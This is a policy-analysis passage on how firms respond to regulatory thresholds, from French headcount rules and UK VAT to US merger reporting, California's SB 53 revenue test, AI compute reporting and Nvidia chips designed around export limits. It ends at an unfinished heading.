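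The researchers estimated that the rules cost France 3.4 percent of GDP. Most of that loss has causes other than firms stopping at 49 employees. French wages can't fall enough to offset the cost of the rules, so the model predicts about 140,000 fewer jobs. With fully flexible wages, the loss would be 1.3 percent of GDP, and only 0.02 percentage points of that would come from lower output. Almost all the rest is what firms spend on complying, which the researchers count as waste. If employees valued the works councils and committees, they might accept lower pay at firms that have them, but wages do not drop above the cutoff. The researchers acknowledge that the rules could have wider benefits, such as fewer accidents for public hospitals to treat.

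Researchers also dispute whether the firms that report 49 employees are that small. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu argue in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* that many employers declare too few workers and that the law's real effects may be limited. *Do firms under-report their workforce as having 49 employees*, a policy brief on this research from the Paris institute IPP, reports that the peak at 49 disappears entirely when researchers calculate each firm's headcount from administrative data on all employees. The legal headcount is hard to work out and is not public, so in practice some of the duties depend on the number the employer declares.

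Garicano and colleagues had considered misreporting and doubted that it mattered much. France had about one inspector for every hundred firms with ten or more employees, the penalties included prison, and workers with contracts and pension rights are hard to hide. But in IPP's account no workers are hidden; they are all in the official records, and the employer has declared a total that is too low. Garicano and colleagues also point out that investment per worker rises just below the cutoff, as if firms were buying machines instead of hiring. A firm that declared 49 of its 53 workers and reported its investment honestly would produce the same pattern.

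Splitting a business into several firms explains at most part of the cluster, because the drop at 50 also appears among firms that belong to no larger group. Counting each group's subsidiaries together made the drop less pronounced, which suggests that some groups had split themselves up.

I think much of the spike at 49 comes from how firms report their headcount. IPP's test isn't conclusive, though, because the headcounts that researchers reconstruct contain errors, which blur a spike. Garicano and his colleagues show that enough measurement error makes the law's effect almost impossible to see on a graph. Misreporting is a poor explanation for the shortage of much larger firms, since an employer with 200 workers can hardly declare 49. Most of the estimated cost comes from that shortage, so it depends on the assumption that the power law would have continued in a straight line without the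 labour rules.

### British firms and the VAT line

A British business must register for value added tax (VAT) when its annual turnover passes a cutoff, which the government raised from £58,000 in 2004 to £81,000 in 2014. A registered business charges VAT on its sales and reclaims the VAT on its purchases. Liu, Lockwood and colleagues linked firms' VAT and corporation tax records for those years in *VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching*. They found that firms clustered just below the cutoff, but also that almost half of the firms below it had registered voluntarily.

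Both choices make sense given who each firm's customers are. Suppose a hair salon takes £78,000 a year from the public, and VAT is 20 percent. If it registers and keeps its prices the same, it owes a sixth of its takings, or £13,000. It can reclaim perhaps £1,000 on shampoo and equipment, so registration costs it £12,000. A workshop with the same turnover that sells parts to registered manufacturers can add the tax to its prices, because its customers will reclaim it. If it spends £30,000 a year on materials, including VAT, it gains £5,000 in reclaimed tax by registering.

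The records fit this account. Firms that buy a lot of inputs and sell mainly to other businesses tend to register voluntarily, while firms that buy little and sell to consumers tend to bunch. The effect of competition is less clear. In the published study, firms with less competition were more likely to register, but the abstract of an earlier version, *VAT notches, voluntary registration and bunching* (Liu and Lockwood, 2016), reports some evidence of the opposite.

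A salon can stay below the cutoff lawfully by closing for two weeks in March, which really reduces its sales, or it can evade the rule by leaving some cash sales out of its books. The 2016 version found suggestive evidence that firms understate their sales, but it did not settle how much of the cluster this explains. Linking two sets of tax records is of limited help here, because a sale the owner never wrote down will be missing from both. An owner who splits one business into two companies is also hard to spot, because each company looks like an honest small firm.

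### American companies and the public float

Several American securities rules apply only to companies above a certain public float, which is the market value of the shares held by outside investors. For many years, companies with a float of $75 million or more had to pay an outside auditor to check their internal financial controls.

Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, found that companies bunched below several of these cutoffs. They estimated that the rules together cost 4.1 percent of the median company's market value. In the published version, *Regulatory costs of being public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024), the lowest estimate for the three rules is 1.2 percent. The researchers compared the distribution of companies with the distribution before each rule existed. This is a better test than comparing it with a smooth curve alone, because a cluster that had always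 been at a round number would also appear in the earlier years.

A company can reduce its float without shrinking its business. Columbia Business School, where Xiao teaches, notes in its summary of the research that a company can change its ratio of debt to equity. If it borrows $10 million to buy back shares from outsiders, its float falls by roughly that amount while its factories and sales stay the same. The company has lawfully lowered the measured number without limiting its growth or filing a false report. A developer does the same when it moves computation to a place where the law does not count it.

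Such changes can be cheap, which makes the cost estimates hard to interpret. The researchers infer a rule's cost from how much size companies seem willing to give up to avoid it. If a company turns away profitable business to cut its float by $5 million, the rule must be costly. If it makes the same cut by swapping shares for debt, it may give up only some legal fees and interest, and the rule may cost little more than that. Both cases produce a cluster of the same size. The cluster at $75 million was also modest and had largely disappeared after 2010.

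Even at the estimated cost, the rules explain only a small part of the fall in the number of public companies. Ewens and his colleagues found that the rules affected whether private companies went public more than whether public companies left the stock market. Companies that stay private because of a cutoff will not appear in a cluster just below it.

### California's $500 million test

Early versions of California's SB 53 had no revenue test. In July 2025 the bill still applied to any developer that had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. At a committee hearing that month, the bill's author agreed to add a second condition of $100 million in annual revenue, a figure Anthropic had recently used in its own proposal for transparency rules. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) gives two reasons for the change. An expert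 group appointed by the governor had warned that compute alone was an imperfect way to decide who should be covered, and the committee did not want to overburden small start-ups.

By September the revenue cutoff had risen to $500 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the increase among several changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. The bill's author also dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. At the same time, he split the duties into two tiers, so that developers above the compute threshold but below the revenue cutoff would have some duties instead of none.

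The higher figure was therefore only partly a retreat. Under the July amendments, a laboratory with a 10^26-operation model and $50 million in revenue would have had no duties, while one with $300 million would have had all of them. Both are now in the lighter tier. Splitting the duties also weakened the incentive to stay below the revenue line, because a company that crosses it already has some of them.

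The test adds up the revenue of the developer and its affiliates. The California Legislature defines an affiliate as anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it or is under common control with it, directly or through intermediaries. If the test counted only the developer's own revenue, a company could train its models in a research subsidiary with no customers and sell them through a sister company with $2 billion in sales, and the subsidiary would count as small. Researchers looked for this kind of splitting among French firms, and merger-notification rules also have to guard against it.

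The Act does not define control, so it is unclear how the clause applies to investors. The law firm Steptoe says in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* that affiliates could include major investors. If a large technology company controls a start-up, the start-up is above the revenue line from its first day, whatever its own revenue. It is less clear whether a minority stake with a board seat counts as control, which gives a founder some reason to limit an investor's rights.

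The clause does not cover independent distributors. If a laboratory licensed its model for $200 million a year to a company it didn't control, and that company resold access for $2 billion, only the $200 million would count as the laboratory's revenue. New York might treat this case differently. New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) has the same $500 million test and definition of an affiliate as California's Act, but unlike that Act, it defines a "person" to include a group acting in concert.

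Both states look at revenue in the preceding calendar year. A company therefore knows its tier at the start of the year, but the heavier duties can take a long time to reach one that is growing fast. Suppose a developer's monthly revenue rises steadily from $20 million in January 2026 to $60 million in December. Its total for the year is $480 million, so it stays in the lighter tier throughout 2027, however much it earns then. Its revenue passes an annual rate of $500 million in July 2026, but the heavier duties begin only in January 2028, almost 18 months later, and a leading laboratory can release several models in that time.

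### A rich laboratory with little revenue

Suppose a laboratory has raised $3 billion from investors, earns $20 million a year and is independent of any larger company. It trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, which is above California's compute threshold. If its chips can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieve 40 percent of that in practice, the training would take about 140 million chip-hours and cost about $280 million at $2 per chip-hour. The laboratory would still be far below the revenue cutoff, because money from investors is not revenue.

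| | Frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Report when it releases a model | Basic facts, such as the release date, languages and intended uses | The same, with summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments |
| Published safety framework | Not required | Required, with a yearly review |
| Summaries of risks from using its models internally | Not required | Sent to the state, by default every three months |
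| Serious safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same |
| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation | The same, with an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalties under the Act | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The last row shows that the lighter tier is weaker than its list of duties suggests. The penalty section applies only to large frontier developers, although National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) mentions penalties of up to $1 million without distinguishing between the tiers. If our laboratory failed to report an incident, it would break the law but not risk that fine. Its employees could still sue over retaliation.

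The gap is widest for a laboratory that does not sell its model. A developer must report on a new model only when it makes the model available to others, so a laboratory that keeps its model for its own research does not have to publish one. Such a laboratory would probably also have too little revenue to count as a large developer, and only large developers must assess and report the risks of internal use. The revenue test therefore tends to exempt the companies for which rules on internal use matter most.

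The laboratory need not be avoiding the law. It may have no revenue because it is young or wants to do research. Revenue is a poor proxy for what the legislators had in mind. In its yearly review, California's Department of Technology must consider whether the definition of a large frontier developer applies to "well-resourced" developers. A laboratory that can spend $280 million on one training run is surely well resourced, and a test based on research spending would include it.

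The argument for sparing such a company is that a start-up with thirty employees has nobody to write a safety framework, and the legislators wanted to leave room for new competitors. I find this more convincing for a developer that trains small models than for one above 10^26. Even if the framework and assessments cost $5 million, that would be less than 2 percent of what our laboratory spent on chips for a single model.

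### How much the older findings say about AI revenue

A French manufacturer can stay at 49 employees for years, but leading AI companies have grown their revenue several-fold in a single year, and one that is about to cross $500 million will usually go on to earn much more.

Suppose the heavier duties cost $10 million a year and a company keeps half of each extra dollar of revenue as profit. It would give up at most $20 million in sales to avoid them, so it would hold back only if it expected revenue between $500 million and $520 million that year. A company whose revenue triples every year has about a 1 in 28 chance of ever finishing a year in that range as it grows. Holding back would also delay the duties by only one year, because staying under $500 million the next year would mean turning away about two-thirds of its sales. I therefore expect very few AI companies to stay small on purpose.

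A developer with steady revenue of about $510 million, by contrast, faces the choice every year, as the hair salon does, and the older findings apply to it much better. But the revenue cutoff matters only if the developer also has a model above 10^26, and probably few companies meet both conditions.

Underreporting also looks less likely than in the French or British cases. A French firm's legal headcount is not public, and a salon's cash sales may leave no record. An AI company sells through contracts and card payments, which leave records. Its investors also watch its revenue closely, so if it is tempted to misstate the figure, it will more often want to overstate it.

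Timing and accounting seem more plausible ways to stay below the cutoff. A company heading for $505 million in revenue could ask a customer to start a $10 million contract in January instead of December. It would lose almost nothing and postpone the heavier duties by a year. A company that sells through a cloud provider might also change how it records its sales. If customers pay $600 million and the provider keeps 20 percent, the developer's revenue could be $600 million or $480 million, depending on which of them is treated as the seller. The Act does not define "annual gross revenues." A developer could rewrite the contract to make the provider the seller without changing the model or its users. Companies manage their public float in a similar way, and I think that older finding is the most likely to apply here.

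The British finding about voluntary registration may also apply to AI developers. California's legislators wrote that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted and published safety frameworks. A developer may do this because business customers ask for it, much as the workshop registers for VAT because registration suits its trade. The heavier tier adds less for such a company, mainly the regular summaries to the state and the risk of a penalty if it breaks its own framework.

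A company also has to meet both conditions before the heavier duties apply, so it can avoid them by missing either one. Suppose it has $2 billion in revenue and plans its first model at 1.1 × 10^26 operations. It would have to give up three-quarters of its sales to get under the revenue threshold, but it could get under the compute threshold by shortening one training run by about a tenth.

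## Reporting and registration cutoffs

A French firm that hires its fiftieth worker faces new costs every year. Other laws require much less of those who cross a threshold, perhaps a form, a fee or an entry in a public register. But a regulator also learns from the form that a merger, a payment or a lobbyist exists, and may then look more closely. People therefore sometimes give up far more to avoid a form than they would spend filling it in.

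Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Trade Commission Announces 2026 HSR Thresholds and Filing Fees* gives a filing cutoff of $133.9 million for American mergers and a lowest filing fee of $35,000. Suppose two companies each plan a $140 million acquisition, and filing costs each of them $135,000 including legal work. One is buying a company in an unrelated trade, and no regulator would object. The other is buying its only local rival and expects $20 million in extra profit from the lost competition. If filing creates a 50 percent chance that the authorities stop the deal, it costs the second buyer another $10 million on average. F, the cost of crossing the line, is therefore $135,000 for the harmless deal and about $10.1 million for the harmful one, so only the second buyer has a good reason to bring the price down by the roughly $6 million needed to avoid filing.

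A reporting cutoff gives the people the regulator most wants to hear from the strongest incentive to avoid it, and it deprives the regulator of the data needed to notice them. The French tax office has records of firms with 49 employees as well as firms with 51, but nobody files a merger report for a deal below the reporting cutoff.

### Mergers that no longer had to be reported

Before 1976, American companies that expected an antitrust challenge often merged quietly and let the authorities find out later, when the two businesses were hard to separate. *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (Stapp, 2019) describes how the government spent 17 years challenging one gas company's purchase of its only potential rival. Congress responded with the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, which requires companies to notify the antitrust agencies of larger mergers and wait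 before closing them. The Act did not change which mergers are legal, and the agencies can still challenge mergers that companies did not have to report.

In 2001 Congress raised the main cutoff for reporting mergers from about $15 million to $50 million. In *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), the economist Thomas Wollmann used this change to study what happens when companies no longer have to report mergers. He compared newly exempt deals with larger deals that companies still had to report. Within each group, he compared mergers between competitors (firms with the same industry code) with all other mergers. A booming economy would raise the number of mergers in all four categories, whereas weaker scrutiny should mainly raise the number of newly exempt mergers between competitors.

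That was the only count to show such a rise. Notifications fell by 70 percent, and investigations of newly exempt deals fell almost to zero. Wollmann (2018) estimates the increase at about 324 mergers between competitors a year in *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”*. The estimate barely changed when he left out software companies, or deals above $150 million. The change brought more than $50 billion of output under fewer owners over ten years, according to the American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019).

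After the reporting threshold rose above deals of this size, rivals attempted mergers they would not otherwise have proposed, rather than shrinking their deals to fit under it. The study is therefore evidence of how much the old reporting requirement had deterred such mergers.

Stapp accepts that the change increased merger activity but objects that the study does not show harm to competition. Industry codes are usually much broader than the markets firms compete in, so two companies with the same code may not be rivals. The agencies blocked only 13 mergers a year before the change and 9 a year after it, too few to show whether enforcement had weakened. Firms might also have made more small deals because they no longer had to pay for filings or worry about mistaken enforcement. Filing costs alone do not explain the increase well, because they fell for every newly exempt merger, while the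 increase was concentrated among competitors.

Wollmann's later work on kidney dialysis measures the harm from exempt acquisitions in one industry. Patients need treatment several times a week and go to a nearby clinic, so a purchase worth a few million dollars can create a local monopoly. The government sets most prices, so clinics compete on quality. *How to Get Away with Merger*, his summary of the research for Microeconomic Insights, covers about 4,000 changes of clinic ownership between 1996 and 2017. Companies had to report only about half of them. When a reported acquisition would have left a very concentrated market, the authorities made the buyer sell clinics in nearly 90 percent of cases. For exempt acquisitions the rate was close to zero, even when they created monopolies. After exempt deals that greatly increased concentration, patients' survival rate fell 2 percentage points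 from a base of 86 percent.

Wollmann estimates that requiring notice of every dialysis merger would have produced about $2.1 billion in benefits and cost the government $10 million, not counting what companies would have spent on filing. Dialysis is also an unusually local business, so the ratio of benefits to costs may be much lower in other industries. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*, another study of the 2001 change, found a shift towards same-industry deals, but with sharp differences between goods and services.

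Exempting a merger also makes it harder for outsiders to find. A company that has to notify the agencies loses nothing by announcing the price, but a company with an exempt deal might attract their attention by doing so. Wollmann's *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* found no published value for about 60 percent of more than 123,000 mergers. After 2001, mergers without a published value rose by nearly 50 percent relative to the others. Wollmann worked out some of the missing prices from annual reports. For example, if a company spent $60 million on acquisitions in a year and one of its two deals cost $25 million, the other must have cost $35 million. Including the undisclosed deals more than doubled his estimate of how much business changed hands in exempt mergers between competitors.

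### Pricing a deal below the line

Wollmann could not test whether companies also priced deals to fall just below the cutoff, because $50 million is such a popular price. He found 293 deals at exactly that figure and only a handful slightly above or below it. But the cutoff has risen almost every year since 2005, usually to a figure too uneven to be a popular price. John Kepler, Vic Naiker and Christopher Stewart used those annual changes in the research they describe in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021). They found more deals than expected just below the cutoff between 2001 and 2019, and the cluster moved with the cutoff each year. They found no such cluster in hotels and real estate, where deals are exempt at any price.

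In deals just below the reporting threshold, buyers more often kept the target's chief executive, paid entirely in cash, and promised later payments that depended on results. These terms may have partly compensated sellers for accepting a lower price, and the later payments also gave buyers some freedom in how they valued the deal. Deals just below the threshold were also more likely to involve direct competitors, and the researchers found that retail prices rose after some of them. This is a clear case of threshold gaming, since the measured price fell while the threat to competition remained.

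The law permits some ways of staying below a reporting cutoff and treats others as violations. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC 2010) illustrates its rule with the sale of a chain of twenty hardware stores. The buyer signs five contracts for $12 million each and completes them on five successive days. If the purpose is to avoid notification, regulators treat the contracts as one deal worth $60 million.

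In a comment on a case against Canon and Toshiba, FTC staff explain that a buyer who really acquires less than the threshold amount of shares has not broken the rule, even if the aim was to escape review. Canon had paid about $6 billion for options and one non-voting share in a Toshiba subsidiary, while a company created for the deal bought all the voting shares for $900. The agencies alleged that Canon had in substance bought the business before filing, and Canon and Toshiba each paid $2.5 million to settle.

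Companies can also choose a type of transaction that the rule does not cover at any price. In December 2025 Nvidia paid $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to technology from the AI chipmaker Groq and hired many of its key employees. The companies apparently filed no merger notice, because the FTC does not count such a licence as an asset and hiring people is not an acquisition. Two senators asked whether the structure was meant to avoid review. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) argues that the anti-avoidance rule should not apply without signs of subterfuge, since Groq still operates and can license its technology to others.

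### Cash reports and the offence of structuring

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 by one person in a day. The bank adds up the transactions and files the report itself, so the customer can't avoid it by understating the amount. The Treasury set the threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). The equivalent in 2023 would have been about $72,880.

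Splitting a sum into smaller transactions to avoid the report is a separate offence called structuring. Congress created it in 1986 after several appeals courts declined to treat such splitting as a crime. Under the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, the offence depends on the person's purpose, so a shop that deposits $9,000 a day because that is what it earns does not commit it. The money does not have to come from crime, and someone who splits up honest savings to prevent a report can face up to five years in prison.

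In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove the defendant knew both that the bank had a duty to report and that structuring was illegal. The U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring* reports that prosecutors then had to drop many pending cases and that people already convicted filed a large number of petitions. Later that year, Congress removed the requirement to prove that the defendant knew structuring was illegal. Since then, prosecutors have had to prove only that the defendant acted to evade the report.

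The authorities also collect information on some transactions below the reporting threshold. Banks must file a suspicious activity report on a transaction of $5,000 or more if it appears designed to evade the cash reporting requirement. The Treasury can order reports at lower amounts in particular places. *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026) describes one such order, which requires certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more.

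Financial institutions filed about 167 million cash reports from 2014 to 2023, and GAO found that law enforcement agencies had opened about 5.4 percent of them through the Treasury's main portal. Some banks found the instructions for adding transactions together unclear, and some investigators had little use for large reports that combined the cash of unrelated people. ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025) reports a bill that would raise the reporting threshold to $30,000, and Roland (2026), in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, describes continued pressure for an increase.

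### Lobbyists and the 20 percent test

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires paid lobbyists to register, but it excludes anyone who spends less than 20 percent of their time for a client on lobbying. Lobbying time includes research and preparation as well as meetings with officials. In 2007, Congress shortened the period over which this share is measured from six months to three, introduced quarterly reports, and raised the penalties.

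Because the test is a ratio, a person can fall below the cutoff without lobbying less. Suppose a consultant works 300 hours for a client in a quarter and spends 70 of them, or 23 percent, lobbying. If the client also buys 100 hours of general strategic advice, the share falls to 17.5 percent.

The number of registered federal lobbyists fell from nearly 15,000 in 2007 to about 12,000 in 2013. The Center for Responsive Politics, which tracks money in American politics, found that nearly half of the people who reported lobbying in 2011 but not in 2012 still worked for the same employer. That pattern fits avoidance, but it also fits people whose work had changed, or who had registered out of caution and then decided they did not need to. The 2007 law gave people one new reason to leave the register, and President Obama added another in January 2009, when he restricted the hiring of recent registered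 lobbyists into his administration.

Official audits reveal little about people who never register. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) examines compliance with the Act, but its main estimates come from reports that lobbyists filed. A consultant who wrongly claims to spend only 15 percent of their time on lobbying has no report for the auditors to check. A missing report is easiest to notice when the person or firm has already registered. Congress referred 12,391 failures to file to the Justice Department between 2016 and 2025, and GAO found that about 46 percent had been resolved by December 2025.

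### Platforms that count their own users

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission can designate an online platform or search engine as "very large" if it averages at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The company must then assess the risks its service creates, pay for yearly audits and accept direct supervision by the Commission. Platforms publish their own user counts every six months, but the Commission can use other information when deciding whether to designate them.

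That power matters when a platform reports a figure below the threshold of 45 million EU users. Pornhub reported 33 million in 2023, but the Commission designated it that December. Telegram reported 41 million in February 2024, and by August the Commission was checking whether the number was accurate. Some platforms are in fact below the threshold, and the Commission removed Stripchat's designation in 2025 after its audience had stayed below 45 million for a year.

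The online fashion retailer Zalando published a total of more than 83 million users but argued that only about 31 million should count, because the rest had not used the part of its site where other companies sell goods. The EU's General Court rejected the argument in September 2025. Zalando could not show which visitors had seen the other sellers' products, so the Commission was entitled to count them all. Under this approach, a platform cannot lower its count by failing to keep records that would separate its users.

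### Developers that count their own compute

AI developers themselves calculate the training compute figure that decides whether a law applies to them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found no independent technical system in the EU, the United States or the United Kingdom for checking that figure or whether developers had disclosed all relevant runs. A cloud company's billing records are only a partial check, because they do not show work done on a developer's own chips or at another provider.

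| Rule | Who produces the number | What period it covers | What the rule adds together | Whether a purpose of avoidance matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US merger notification | The merging companies | Usually one deal | Steps that are one deal in substance | Yes, but a deal truly below the line is lawful |
| US cash report | The bank | One day | One person's cash transactions | Yes, splitting to evade the report is a crime |
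| US lobbyist registration | The lobbyist or employer | Three months | Lobbying time for one client | Not if the true share is below 20 percent |
| EU Digital Services Act | The platform, subject to the Commission's decision | Six-month average | Users of one service | No, the number decides |
| AI compute thresholds | The developer | A model's training | Compute used for one model | No, although the EU can designate a model below the line |

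Compute is harder for an outsider to check than most of the other numbers. The size of a merger can be checked against the contract and with the seller, and a bank has little reason to help its customers avoid a report. The Commission can compare a platform's user count with web traffic estimates from several companies. For a closed AI model, outsiders often have to guess the number of parameters and training tokens, which are used to estimate compute.

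California gets less information than Europe about models just below its reporting threshold. Its frontier law requires no report on these models, so the state may not know they exist. In Europe, developers of general-purpose models above the lower threshold of 10^23 must document how they trained them, including the compute used, and give that documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. Officials can therefore ask about a model well before it reaches 10^25. They still depend on the developer's figures, but a false answer stays on record, and they can later compare it with other evidence.

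Europe also gives developers more reason to worry about regulators' attention. The Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, much as the antitrust agencies can seek to stop a merger, while California's frontier law gives the state no power to block a release. The merger findings therefore apply more closely to Europe, and most closely to a developer that suspects its model would do badly in a safety evaluation. A leading laboratory that already publishes its test results and lets government institutes examine its models attracts much less new attention by crossing the threshold than a company few officials have heard of.

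A purpose test like the one for cash would be awkward to apply to an ordinary decision to train with less compute, because developers often do so to save money. But concealing that several training runs belong to one model, so that each appears to fall below a threshold, would be evasion wherever the law counts them together. A model's cumulative training compute never goes down, whereas a lobbyist can fall below 20 percent next quarter and a platform can lose users. A developer that wants to keep a model below the threshold therefore has to plan for it before or during training, when its engineers are writing budgets and booking chips, and officials may be able to learn from those records why it chose that amount of compute.

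## AI chips built to fit export limits

American export rules for AI chips provide the clearest case of products designed to fit a numeric cutoff. Since October 2022, companies have needed a government licence to ship the most powerful AI chips to China. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which issues the licences, at first presumed it would refuse them. It published the limits that determined which chips needed a licence, and Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, made special versions for China that stayed just within those limits. The limits apply to a chip's speed rather than the operations in a training run, but a chip designer near the cutoff faces the same kind of notch as an AI developer near a compute threshold.

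### Fast chips with a slower link

The first limits came in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A chip needed a licence only if it met two conditions at once. It had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and its processing performance had to reach 4,800. The Bureau calculated that performance by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. AI chips typically run 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the product comes out about the same for either. The A100 runs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives

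312 × 16 = 4,992

The A100's main link to other chips runs at 600 gigabytes per second, so the chip needed an export licence. Link speed mattered because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. A gaming card can calculate as fast as an A100, but it exchanges data with other cards much more slowly, so the rule did not cover it.

About a month after the rule came out, Nvidia confirmed that it was offering Chinese customers a new chip, the A800. It calculated as fast as the A100, but its link ran at 400 gigabytes per second. In early 2023 Nvidia made the H800 by cutting the link on its newer H100 from 900 gigabytes per second to 400. The H800 scored about 15,800 for processing, more than three times the limit, but needed no licence because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions. Nvidia could therefore choose which number to lower, and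 it chose the one that mattered less to its customers. It could not simply slow the A100's link in software, because the rule also covered chips that could be programmed to reach 600 gigabytes per second.

Buyers lost fairly little performance. If a training run on A100s spends a tenth of its time waiting for data to pass between chips, it would take about 5 percent longer on A800s, which have a slower link. A run that waits as much on H100s would take 12.5 percent longer on H800s, and a buyer could make up the difference with more chips. Good software can also hide much of the wait by moving data while the chips are still calculating. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had used this method to train its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months. V3 uses 37 billion parameters on each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives about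 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the higher European threshold.

The Bureau of Industry and Security took a year to respond. In its response, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it also defended the short notice it had given for the first rule, arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. With the A800, those buyers had nearly twice that long to stock up on chips.

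### Performance per square millimetre

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the link condition, around which, as the Georgetown University research centre CSET points out, Nvidia had designed its Chinese chips. The new test used two quantities. Total processing performance, or TPP, is a tidier version of the old score:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bits per operation)

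The 2 follows the industry's habit of counting a multiplication and the addition after it as two operations. Performance density divides the result by the size of the chip:

performance density = TPP ÷ (silicon area in square millimetres)

A data-centre chip now needed a licence if its TPP reached 4,800, however slow its link, or if its TPP reached 1,600 and its density reached 5.92. The Bureau added the density condition because buyers could otherwise get the same computing power from a larger number of smaller chips. If Nvidia cut an A100 into three equal pieces, each would have a TPP of only 1,664. But each would also have a third of the area, so its density would stay at about 6.0 and it would still need a licence. Cutting the chip into four would avoid the licence requirement, since each piece would have a TPP of 1,248, but the buyer would then have four times as many chips to connect.

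A designer can also lower the density by making the chip bigger. The Bureau limited this by counting only the chip area made with modern, non-planar transistors, so adding cheap, older silicon does not lower the density.

The Bureau created a middle band below these limits for data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. A company could sell these chips to China without a licence if it notified the Bureau first and the government raised no objection within 25 days. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres were exempt if their TPP was below 4,800, whatever their density. Those above 4,800 could be sold without a licence through the same notification process.

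### The H20 and the RTX 4090D

Nvidia's next data-centre chip for China, the H20, used the same silicon as the H100 with most of its processing power switched off. It performs 74 trillion multiply-and-add steps per second on 16-bit numbers, and its area is 814 square millimetres:

TPP = 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368

performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

The H20's TPP was therefore about 1 percent below the middle band's threshold of 2,400. Its performance density was also below the threshold of 3.2, but only because the chip is so large. With the same performance on less than 740 square millimetres, it would have needed the notice. The rule had made it sensible for Nvidia to use a bigger and more modern chip than it needed for less than half the A100's processing performance.

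Nvidia also trimmed a gaming card, the RTX 4090, which has a TPP of about 5,285. Ten weeks after the Bureau announced the new test, the company launched the RTX 4090D, which has 11 percent fewer processing cores and a TPP of about 4,710. The 4090D's density is well above 5.92, but the density limit does not apply to gaming chips.

The table sets Nvidia's specifications beside the quantities in the rules. The figures are rounded, and speeds are in gigabytes per second.

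| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link to other chips | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 8.7 | 64 | 1,000 |
| RTX 4090D | 4,710 | 7.7 | 64 | 1,000 |

The 2023 test did not cover the link or the memory, so Nvidia gave the H20 the H100's full link speed and faster memory than the H100 itself. The H20 was still much weaker for training, with less than a sixth of the H100's processing performance, but it can be faster at running a finished model. To write one token for one user, a chip has to read the whole model from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored in 8 bits each, takes up 70 gigabytes, which the H20 can read about 57 times a second and the H100 about 48 times.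 The H100 is faster when it serves many users at once, because it can then use each reading of the memory for all of them.

In December 2023 the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around a cutoff and it enabled AI, she would restrict its export the next day. The government did not require a licence for the H20 until April 2025, 16 months later and under a different president.

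### A licence requirement by letter

The government imposed that requirement in a letter to Nvidia and did not change the published test. The letter covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory speed or link speed, the two quantities the formula ignored. The letter worked much like a designation under the EU's AI Act.

The published rules already treated memory inconsistently. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), fast memory needed a licence when sold separately, but not when sold in the same package as a processor. A company could therefore send the kind of memory used in the H20 to China without a licence if it was inside an H20.

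Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for H20 inventory and orders it could no longer use. The effective ban lasted about three months. In July 2025 the company said officials had promised to grant licences, and in August President Trump agreed to allow the sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue. By then Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

### A limit drawn around existing chips

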